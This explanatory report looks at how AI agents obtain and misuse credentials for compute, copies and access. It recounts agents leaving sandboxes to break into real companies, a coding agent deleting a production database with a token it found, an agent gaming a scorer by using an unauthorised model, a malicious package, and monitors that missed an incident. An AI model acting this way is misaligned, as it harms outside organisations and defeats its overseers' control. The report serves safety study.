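# Credential theft as a route for AI agents to gain compute, copies and access

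## What is a credential, and what can an AI agent gain with one?

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who is asking, such as a password, a key to an online service or a signed token. AI agents are language models that software runs in a loop with tools so that they can act over many steps. They handle credentials constantly, because much of the work people give them takes place inside someone's account. In 2026 some agents also used credentials that nobody had given them. A prominent case is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

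An agent with the right credential could in principle obtain computing power, start more copies of itself, or reach systems far outside its task. What it could actually gain varies widely with the kind of credential.

### How an agent works and why it holds credentials

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing a goal and a list of possible actions. The model generates reasoning and then names an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns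 an answer or the run meets a stopping condition. The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems.

AI agents use credentials at two points. The first is the link between harness and model. For many agents, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) sit on a developer's servers, and the harness reaches them over the internet with an API key, a string that lets a program use an online service, with the use billed to the key's owner. Such an agent therefore needs a credential before it can do any work.

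Agents need more credentials for the work they are given. An agent that repairs software has to read from and write to a code repository, and one that manages a calendar needs access to the calendar. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect office agents to need delegated access to several data sources at once. Kinniment and colleagues gave the agents working accounts for most of their tests, because agents of that time often failed to open accounts themselves.

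How much access to give an agent is unsettled. Security engineers like to grant "least privilege", meaning no more access than the task requires, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do that when it is hard to predict which actions an agent will need to take. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

It also matters where the credentials are stored. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the harness, the sandbox and the credentials shared one container, so code that the model wrote ran alongside the credentials. An outsider who planted an instruction in text the agent would read (a prompt injection) could expose them just by getting the model to look at its own environment. Anthropic has since moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

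### Authentication, authorisation and expiry

A hotel key card is an everyday example of a credential. When a guest checks in, the clerk looks at her passport to confirm that she is the person on the booking. Establishing who is asking is called authentication. The clerk then decides what she may open, which is authorisation, and gives her a card that opens only room 412 and the gym. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits, in this case opening those two doors. The card stops working at its expiry, noon on Thursday. If she loses it on Tuesday, the clerk can cancel it before then, which is called revocation.

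Computer credentials share two weaknesses with key cards. First, the lock checks only the card, not who is holding it, so anyone who picks up the card can get in. Second, many hotel locks are not connected to the front desk and open based only on the data on the card, so a cancelled card may keep working until it expires.

An access token is a credential, often short-lived, that grants a stated set of permissions. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud suppliers, lists what a token must contain: its issuer, the user or program it represents, the service it is meant for, the time of issue, the period in which it is valid, and a unique identifier. A digital signature covers all of this, so any later change to the contents can be detected.

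In the large systems that Galluzzo and Regenscheid have in mind, the receiving service checks a token's signature and dates without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it makes revocation unreliable because a token can't always be cancelled everywhere immediately. Their main remedy is to keep tokens short-lived, and they recommend that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. To spare users from logging in every hour, many systems add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Somebody who steals only an access token can use it for the rest of the hour, but somebody who also steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until the issuer notices and refuses.

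API keys are cruder. Many have no expiry date at all, and work until somebody revokes them.

### Why a signing key is worth more than a token

A signing key is a secret that a system uses to issue tokens, and whoever holds it can make new valid ones. It is like the machine that writes a hotel's key cards. A stolen card opens one room until it expires, but a thief who has the machine can make a card for any room and any date.

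The limits on a stolen token, such as its user, service, scope and expiry, are all written in the token itself. Anyone who holds the signing key can create tokens with whatever limits they choose. They can name an administrator as the user and set a new expiry each time, and services that check the signature will accept it as valid. Revoking one forged token achieves little, because the attacker can make another in moments. The defender has to withdraw the key itself, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

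Signing keys also last longer than tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing them after at most 30 days where a cloud company uses common key management for many customers, and after at most a year where an organisation runs its own system. A 30-day key lasts 720 times as long as a one-hour token. Galluzzo, quoted in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, said that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the forgeries look legitimate.

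Human intruders showed the value of such keys well before agents did. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount an attack in which foreign actors obtained a signing key that a technology vendor had inadvertently exposed. The key belonged to the vendor's commercial service and should not have worked against its government customers, but the government-side systems failed to check this, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. A signing key opens only the systems that accept its signature, so with proper checks, a key that serves one customer gives an intruder far less access than one that serves thousands.

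### Compute, copies and wider access

Compute is processing capacity, here mostly that of the specialised chips (GPUs) that run models. An agent uses compute at every step, because each step requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. With more compute, an agent can take more steps, or more agents can work at the same time. An agent can use a credential to get compute in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

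One kind of credential is an API key to a hosted model. The holder sends requests, the provider runs the model on its own machines, and the provider bills the key's owner. The holder doesn't need to install anything and can start as many instances as the account's rate and spending limits allow. But the weights never leave the provider. Every request passes through the provider's systems, where staff or automatic filters can examine it. If the provider revokes the key, all the instances that depend on it stop.

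The other is an account with a cloud company, which rents out machines. The machines come without a model, so to run one the holder has to get a set of weights and a harness and install both. The cloud company can see that a customer is renting servers and can close the account, but it does not ordinarily read the inputs and outputs of a model running there. A cloud account therefore offers more independence than a hosted-model key but takes much more work to use. Two of the twelve tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023 show the difference. In one, the agent had to write a second agent that called OpenAI's hosted models. In the other, it received an Amazon cloud account and had to get GPT-J, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on a rented server.

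Neither task would have produced a full copy of the agent, which requires the same weights, harness, instructions and stored memory. GPT-J on a rented server is a different and weaker model. A cloud account might be enough for an agent whose weights are public, but an agent built on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the developer's servers. A hosted-model key avoids that obstacle, but only for models that the provider offers to the key's owner. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that only a small number of its staff used, so an ordinary customer's API key would not have started another instance of it.

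Autonomous replication means that an agent obtains compute and sets up working copies of itself without human help. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Extra instances on the provider's own hardware would qualify if nobody responsible knew of them, so a rogue deployment does not require replication onto outside machines. Stolen tokens could be one route to such a deployment. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The warning concerns a human attacker, but the tokens would work equally well for an agent.

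Kinniment and colleagues used a wider concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers making money, turning money or other resources into compute, installing the agent's own weights and harness on new systems, and changing strategy when one fails. A stolen cloud login could replace the first two, since someone else pays for the compute, but the agent would still have to install itself and adapt its strategy.

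Wider access is a simpler gain, and the agent doesn't need to copy itself to get it. A credential gives its holder access to data and systems, and the data may include more credentials. Using these to move from limited permissions on a system to greater ones is privilege escalation. The hotel guest's card opens only room 412, but if a housekeeper has left a master card on the desk there, the guest can use it to open other rooms. The permissions on a credential are therefore a poor guide to how much damage its loss will do.

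### Whose doing is it?

Accounts of AI and stolen credentials run together several things that differ in how the credential was obtained and by whom.

Sometimes an agent already has a credential legitimately and uses it for something the credential's owner never intended. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. The agents used it to leave messages for one another, which nobody had anticipated. At that stage they had not exploited a flaw, because the login permitted what they did.

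An agent may instead find a credential that someone has exposed by accident. People mistakenly publish keys and tokens in code and datasets, and a program that reads a lot will find some. OpenAI reports that one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. An agent can get such a credential without breaking in, but using it still means entering someone else's account.

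Breaking in to take a credential is a further step, because the agent must first defeat some protection. In the same incident, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure to obtain credentials for its production systems, which serve its users. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and argues that the agents relied mainly on service credentials once they could run code.

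The agent did all of these things itself, in the sense that no person chose the act, but that does not explain why it did them. OpenAI describes its agents' conduct as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. That would make it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A more general argument is that agents seek access and compute as instrumental goals, meaning things that help them reach some other goal.

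Theft by a human is different from theft by an AI agent, even when AI is involved throughout. A fault left an agent run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, open to the public internet for several days (METR, 2026). An attacker found the agent, prompted it to reveal its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. A better-behaved agent might have refused to reveal the key, but it was a person who sought it out, took it and used it. It is also human theft when an outsider plants an instruction in a web page that gets an agent to hand over a password. Such cases are good evidence of what a credential is worth and how long a theft can go unnoticed, but not evidence that agents take credentials of their own accord.

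## How much computing can one stolen credential supply?

Reported credential thefts have supplied from a few thousand dollars' worth of model use to about $1 million worth. People directed all of these thefts, though some used AI agents for part of the work. The sums are still relevant to what an agent could gain, because a provider charges the same for a request no matter who sends it.

### The METR theft

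The most detailed account of a single stolen key comes from METR, which lost one in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server and managing them through a dashboard built largely with AI-written code. The researcher meant to keep the dashboard behind a Google login, but a flaw in the code silently turned off the login check, so an outsider could ask an agent for its key. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for hastily built AI projects, so the attacker probably did not target METR specifically.

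The key gave access only to models that were already public, and METR found no sign that the attacker got anything else. Over about three weeks, the attacker used credits that METR says "would have been worth approximately $600,000", or about $29,000 a day over 21 days. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the $600,000 is the commercial value of the use and not a loss to METR, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out. METR does not say which prices it used to calculate that value.

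METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed for so long. Its staff run very large evaluations, so they were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages. Its internal dashboard did not show every user when the provider was rejecting requests that exceeded the rate limit. METR was also not paying for the credits, so spending had no natural ceiling, and there was no way at the time to limit a key of that kind.

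### The market in stolen model access

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running large language models on someone else's account without permission. The cloud security company Sysdig described the practice in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that an attacker using the most expensive models of the time could cost a victim over $100,000 a day.

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has since seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These intruders often used their first credential to look for more, so the largest totals may not have come from a single credential.

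Thieves can also run up large bills on small accounts. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico whose stolen Google Cloud key produced over $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, against a usual bill of $180 a month. A default setting reportedly made this worse, because it can let old, publicly visible keys for services such as Google Maps call Google's Gemini models. A key that was nearly worthless when its owner published it can therefore become valuable later. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a physician building a medical app reports that his coding agent put a key in the public part of the app without warning him, and that whoever found it ran up about $6,700 in charges.

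A count of requests gives a better idea than dollar figures of how much work an agent could do with such access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case Google studied in which the intruder made more than 500,000 calls to hosted models in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 calls a second. An agent makes roughly one call per step, so if each step took ten seconds, the same traffic would keep more than 170 agents busy at once. The real number could be well above or below that, since calls differ greatly in length.

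Most thieves seem to want money more than model output. Some specialise in gaining access, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and sell access to them. One such service left a single victim company with almost $1 million in model costs, according to Sugue, while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. In 2024, Sysdig found that buyers included people banned by model providers and people in sanctioned countries.

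Demand for stolen AI accounts is growing. Their average price more than doubled during 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Some attackers now search for new victims on an industrial scale. The company Pillar Security set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine.

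### Getting machines instead of model output

These cases mainly involved hosted models. There is less evidence of thieves using stolen cloud accounts to rent machines, and the amounts are much smaller.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working credentials for a company's Amazon cloud account in storage the company had left public, and had administrator access eight minutes later. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the intruder's code, partly because the code referred to an online repository that does not exist. The intruder then used 19 identities within the account and called nine hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1.

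Then the intruder, who had administrator access to the company's whole account, tried to rent GPUs at the victim's expense. Five attempts to start one of Amazon's large GPU machines failed because Amazon had too little free capacity. A sixth attempt, for a smaller machine with eight A100 GPUs, succeeded, but the intruder shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not establish why. The machine cost $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 for a month of continuous use. At that rate, five minutes cost less than $3.

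SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a Google report of 8 September on a group that was probably after money. After breaking into one organisation's cloud systems, the group set up a team of AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting. Multiplying those thousands by METR's $600,000 would be a mistake, because many kinds of credential, such as database passwords, cannot be used to run models.

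The same report describes an intruder who used an exposed access token in April to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense. Mitchell, apparently describing the same case, adds that the intruder had to request higher GPU quotas to keep the work going. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google also suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing a downloadable model on cloud machines it had broken into. This kept the group's prompts away from the companies that sell hosted models and monitor their use. Neither account gives the number of GPUs involved.

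### What $600,000 would buy in GPU time

If renting one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, $600,000 buys 300,000 to 600,000 GPU-hours. That would keep roughly 600 to 1,200 GPUs running continuously for the three weeks (504 hours) that METR's thief had the key. Amazon's price in the Sysdig case was higher, at about $4.10 per A100-hour. At that price, the same sum buys about 146,000 GPU-hours, or about 290 GPUs for three weeks.

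This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The thief had credit for model output at the provider's price, which has to cover much more than renting chips. The provider also chose the hardware and shared it among many customers, so the number of GPUs that actually served the thief could be far from any of these figures.

A thief also can't exchange API credits directly for machines. To get GPUs, the thief would have to sell the access first, and a price of $60 a month for unlimited use suggests that stolen access sells for a small fraction of its list price. Even with cash, the thief might find no machines available, as Sysdig's intruder did.

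An agent could therefore spend the full $600,000 only on more instances of a model the provider sells, not on hardware to run a copy of its own weights.

### What ends the use

Quotas limit how fast a thief can use computing through a stolen account. A provider may cap the number of requests per minute or the number of GPUs a customer can rent, and a customer who wants more has to ask. But a quota only slows the thief down, and large customers have high quotas because they need them.

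A spending limit blocks further use of a key once charges reach a fixed sum. According to Sugue, Google advises companies to set one and to restrict each key to particular models. METR found that some keys don't allow spending limits. It has since added spending alerts where it can, but an alert works only if somebody reads it and acts.

Without a limit, the theft usually continues until somebody notices the cost. After two days, the team in Mexico had a bill more than 450 times its normal monthly total, an increase that is easy to notice. METR's thief used seven times as much over three weeks, but the use blended in with large experiments. The most valuable key to steal may therefore belong to an organisation that already uses a lot of compute and doesn't look closely at who is using it.

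Revoking access stops the thief only if the defender finds everything the thief holds. METR's attacker had also set up a lasting way back into the researcher's server, so replacing the one key would not have been enough. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. Sysdig's intruder had prepared a tool for issuing new model credentials, but lost access before using it. If the tool had been running, cancelling the original credentials would have achieved much less.

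### From human thieves to agents

An account has the same limits whether an agent or a person uses it, so the evidence on quotas, prices and revocation applies well to agents. Much of the evidence on technical difficulty also applies, because agents already do a large part of the work. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which a language-model agent handled the stages after the initial break-in. It used stolen cloud credentials to reach a database and copied the contents. The whole attack lasted less than an hour and yielded data rather than compute.

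As of September, Google had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system against a real target. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous teams of agents. A person still had to decide to attack and start the agents.

At least one report describes an agent using outside computing that nobody had given it. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, technology chief of the cloud company Modal, on a rogue agent in July 2026. One of Modal's customers had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and the agent used it without needing a credential. Bubna's statement does not give the amount of computing, but a sandbox provides far less than a rack of GPUs.

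Human thieves also have advantages that an agent acting alone would lack. They own computers and have bank accounts. When a victim revokes a key, the thieves lose some income and can look for another key the next day. An agent would lose every instance running on that key, and only an instance running elsewhere could start again. Human thieves can also buy from specialists in an existing market, whereas an agent would have to find and pay these sellers or do every step itself.

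An agent might use up a stolen credential much faster than a reseller would. A reseller can sell only as much as customers want to buy, while a large group of agents could send requests up to the account's rate limit. This would get more work out of each hour of access but also make the theft easier to notice.

The published sums are probably well above the average. A victim who loses $50 has little reason to write about it, and Google's $1 million is the top of a range for which it has not published a typical figure. METR's case was also unusual because there was no bill to notice and no way to cap the key's usage. A more typical key, with a modest quota and an owner who checks the bill every month, would supply far less than $600,000 worth of computing.

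## When have AI agents used credentials they were not given?

People chose to commit the thefts behind those bills, but agents have also taken or misused credentials on their own initiative. The published cases of this are fewer, and none supplied computing on the scale of METR's loss. But they disrupted one company for 30 hours and gave agents access to the systems of several organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. Some happened during everyday work, when an agent looked for a way round an obstacle. The most serious happened in security tests, where an agent told to break into a simulated target broke into a real one.

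### Everyday work

PocketOS is a software company that mainly serves car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database. The founder, Jeremy Crane (lifeof_jer), described the loss on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data, without requiring confirmation. In nine seconds, a single request erased the database and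 the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

The deletion was obvious without a monitoring system. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane counted 30 hours of disruption, though he and Railway both say the data has since been restored. Crane blames failures at both vendors, but he is the injured party, and PocketOS may share some of the blame because a token with those powers was in a file the agent could read. The agent also listed the safety rules it had violated, which Crane calls a written confession. The list is poor evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and in answer to a question.

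The PocketOS token belonged to the company the agent was working for, so the agent exceeded its task but did not enter an outsider's account. The same may be true of some incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested extensively internally before releasing it to selected customers. According to unsigned notes titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model read credentials for messaging services, source control (where developers store code) and Anthropic's own API, which is a step short of using them. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic attributes such incidents to the model taking excessive measures to complete difficult tasks set by users, and reports that all the severe ones involved earlier versions of the model.

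Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour. In the one that concerns credentials, Claude worked around a website's restriction to get data meant only for visitors who had a token or paid a fee. This may have been unauthorised access without a stolen credential, since an agent can get past a token check without using anyone's token. Anthropic gave few details and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. It describes the real-world impact of all four kinds as minimal. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

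### When an agent's own account ran out of credit

A case from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, retold in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), bears more directly on compute. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a password for access to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and told to solve a problem with its help. The account had no credits left. The agent noted in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but also that the scorer checked only the final output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that model instead.

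In this account, the agent broke an instruction about which model to use but did not take anyone's credential, and the harm was at most a misleading test result. The agent did replace its lost compute without asking the person who set the task. A free service was available, so the case doesn't show what the agent would have done if the only working substitute had required someone else's key.

### Security tests that reached real companies

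Anthropic's most serious cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Taking credentials is a normal way to do this. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that it applies to released models, as developers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

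Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three incidents to come to light. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four separate runs, the model attacked the real company. It took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

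In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to get the fictional company's systems to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a malware scanner at a security company. The package sent that company's credentials to the agent, which used them to enter other systems, including a database.

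Earlier in the same run, the agent needed a phone number to open an account. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors to pay for one, and it also looked for cryptocurrency, but it failed to obtain any money.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials the application had exposed. Late in the run, it noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

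In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened the previous January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely, but its preliminary assessment is that the incident was no more severe than the others.

These agents gained access, but none gained extra instances or a copy of itself. Each was a single instance that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours and kept trying to solve its exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the activity, even though Claude made no attempt to hide it.

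It is less clear whether Claude knew that it was using real companies' credentials. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement in September, after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts with the evidence changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence about permission, and attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

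### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

Anthropic found these incidents only because it searched for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations, using AI agents to search the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The agents found the three incidents within about a day. The incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500.

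The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them while assembling transcripts for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. The set included the January incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These came from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks), logs of agents working under other agents, and other sources. Most were records of testing and training rather than customer sessions.

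The search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed them and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is reassuring about break-ins on the scale of the four incidents, but less so about smaller misuse. An agent that picked up a colleague's token on an internal network might leave no sign of internet access, so the first stage would miss it. The second stage relied on a model to interpret another model's transcript, which it can misread. Anthropic tested a different set of monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's insistence that everything was simulated.

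### Measured rates

Anthropic tested several models on the same set of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with credentials or files outside it that the agent had no permission to use. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Mythos 5 used such credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, or about 700. The rates were much lower for three newer models: 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, and 3.1%, or about 56 scenarios, for Mythos 5.2.

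A newer test, Siren, distinguishes looking at a resource from misusing it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes. The bait outside the sandbox is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet, and it would help the model finish the task. No scenario gives the model permission to leave the sandbox. According to Faisal, Siren has 26 such environments and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios.

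Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios. They went on to what Anthropic calls misaligned use, which no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was higher for older models, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

Both tests show a large improvement within a few model generations, but their published figures combine credentials with files and, in Siren, with services. The rate for credentials alone could be higher or lower.

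The rates also depend heavily on the task's wording. Some Siren prompts granted wide powers over the machine, and others asked for a thorough search and a report of everything the model had looked at. Removing such text lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

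The rates were much higher in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The exercise had no solution within its stated scope, so an agent could either give up or break the rules. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

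### Why the disclosed cases do not give a rate for normal use

The disclosed cases are not enough to calculate how often agents misuse credentials in everyday work, because they give neither the total number of misuses nor the number of occasions when misuse was possible.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, though not all of them involve credentials. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the ones it found most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic may have published more than OpenAI, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often.

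The record also favours incidents that are easy to detect. Crane was almost certain to notice the loss of his database, but an agent that uses a token it was not given, finishes its task and leaves everything intact may never be noticed. METR reports that none of the 44 incidents involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

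The one-in-23,500 figure from Anthropic's first review also can't be treated as a rate for normal use. The model in those runs was instructed to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards, which probably made misuse more likely than it is in an office. But most of the runs may never have given the agent a real outside target, which would lower the figure. Safeguards also differ between products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with the widely available Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Siren tested Mythos 5.2 with the product safeguards off, so its results don't directly describe what Fable's customers will see.

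*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that monitoring of actual use found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. Anthropic gives the same upper limit for unwanted actions by a later model, Mythos 5.1. A completion is a single output from the model, roughly one step of an agent's work, so the share of affected tasks can be much larger. If a task took 200 steps and unwanted actions were spread evenly at the full 0.01%, about 2% of tasks would contain one. The share of tasks involving credential misuse may be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and also covers many other kinds of unwanted action.

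A better estimate would come from a fixed sample of ordinary sessions, scored by the same rules whether or not anything went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* takes this approach with 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset and the researchers' own coding agents. Using real transcripts also avoids the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers scored two kinds of misbehaviour, including overstating success. Measuring something as rare as credential misuse would take a much bigger sample. If it happened in one session in 10,000, a sample of 8,600 would contain fewer than one case on average, and finding none would show only that the rate was probably below about one in 2,900.

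## How did credentials widen the agents' access in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, was much larger than anything Anthropic found. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They started with tokens that strangers had left on the public internet, and within three days they had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. They advanced mostly by using credentials, but at several points a credential was useful only in combination with a software flaw.

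### The test setting

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The tasks use the same capture-the-flag format as Anthropic's exercises, and OpenAI had likewise switched off its cybersecurity safeguards.

Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, but it could reach OpenAI's internal package store. The store ran JFrog's Artifactory software, which was connected to the internet so it could fetch new packages from public sources. An agent that could misuse Artifactory could therefore get online.

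METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. The safeguards that customers get with that model were off in the test.

### Exposed tokens in May, administrator access in June

Agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens two months earlier. OpenAI reports that on 13 May 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. The agent was allowed to browse the web through a controlled channel. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and used a publicly exposed token to look for it there.

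On 26 May, other agents with web access found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository for storing files. One agent then used a token to set up a proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service. The proxy was a small web application that passed requests on to other websites.

The agent used a stranger's credential to run its own program, a proxy, on another company's servers. A proxy needs very little computing power and does not run a model. This happened in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion.

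On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run greatly expanded their access inside OpenAI. They combined their shared login for installing packages with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens, and received a valid administrator token. One agent used it to create a lasting user account. Over the next eight days, agents ran their own commands on Artifactory, until the volume of their activity made it unavailable on 4 July.

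OpenAI took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new research work. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### From exposed tokens to production credentials

By 8 July, agents could again send requests to the internet through Artifactory. The next day, one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, then exploited further flaws in Artifactory to get past OpenAI's limits on outgoing traffic. OpenAI attributes this escape to software flaws and mentions no stolen credential.

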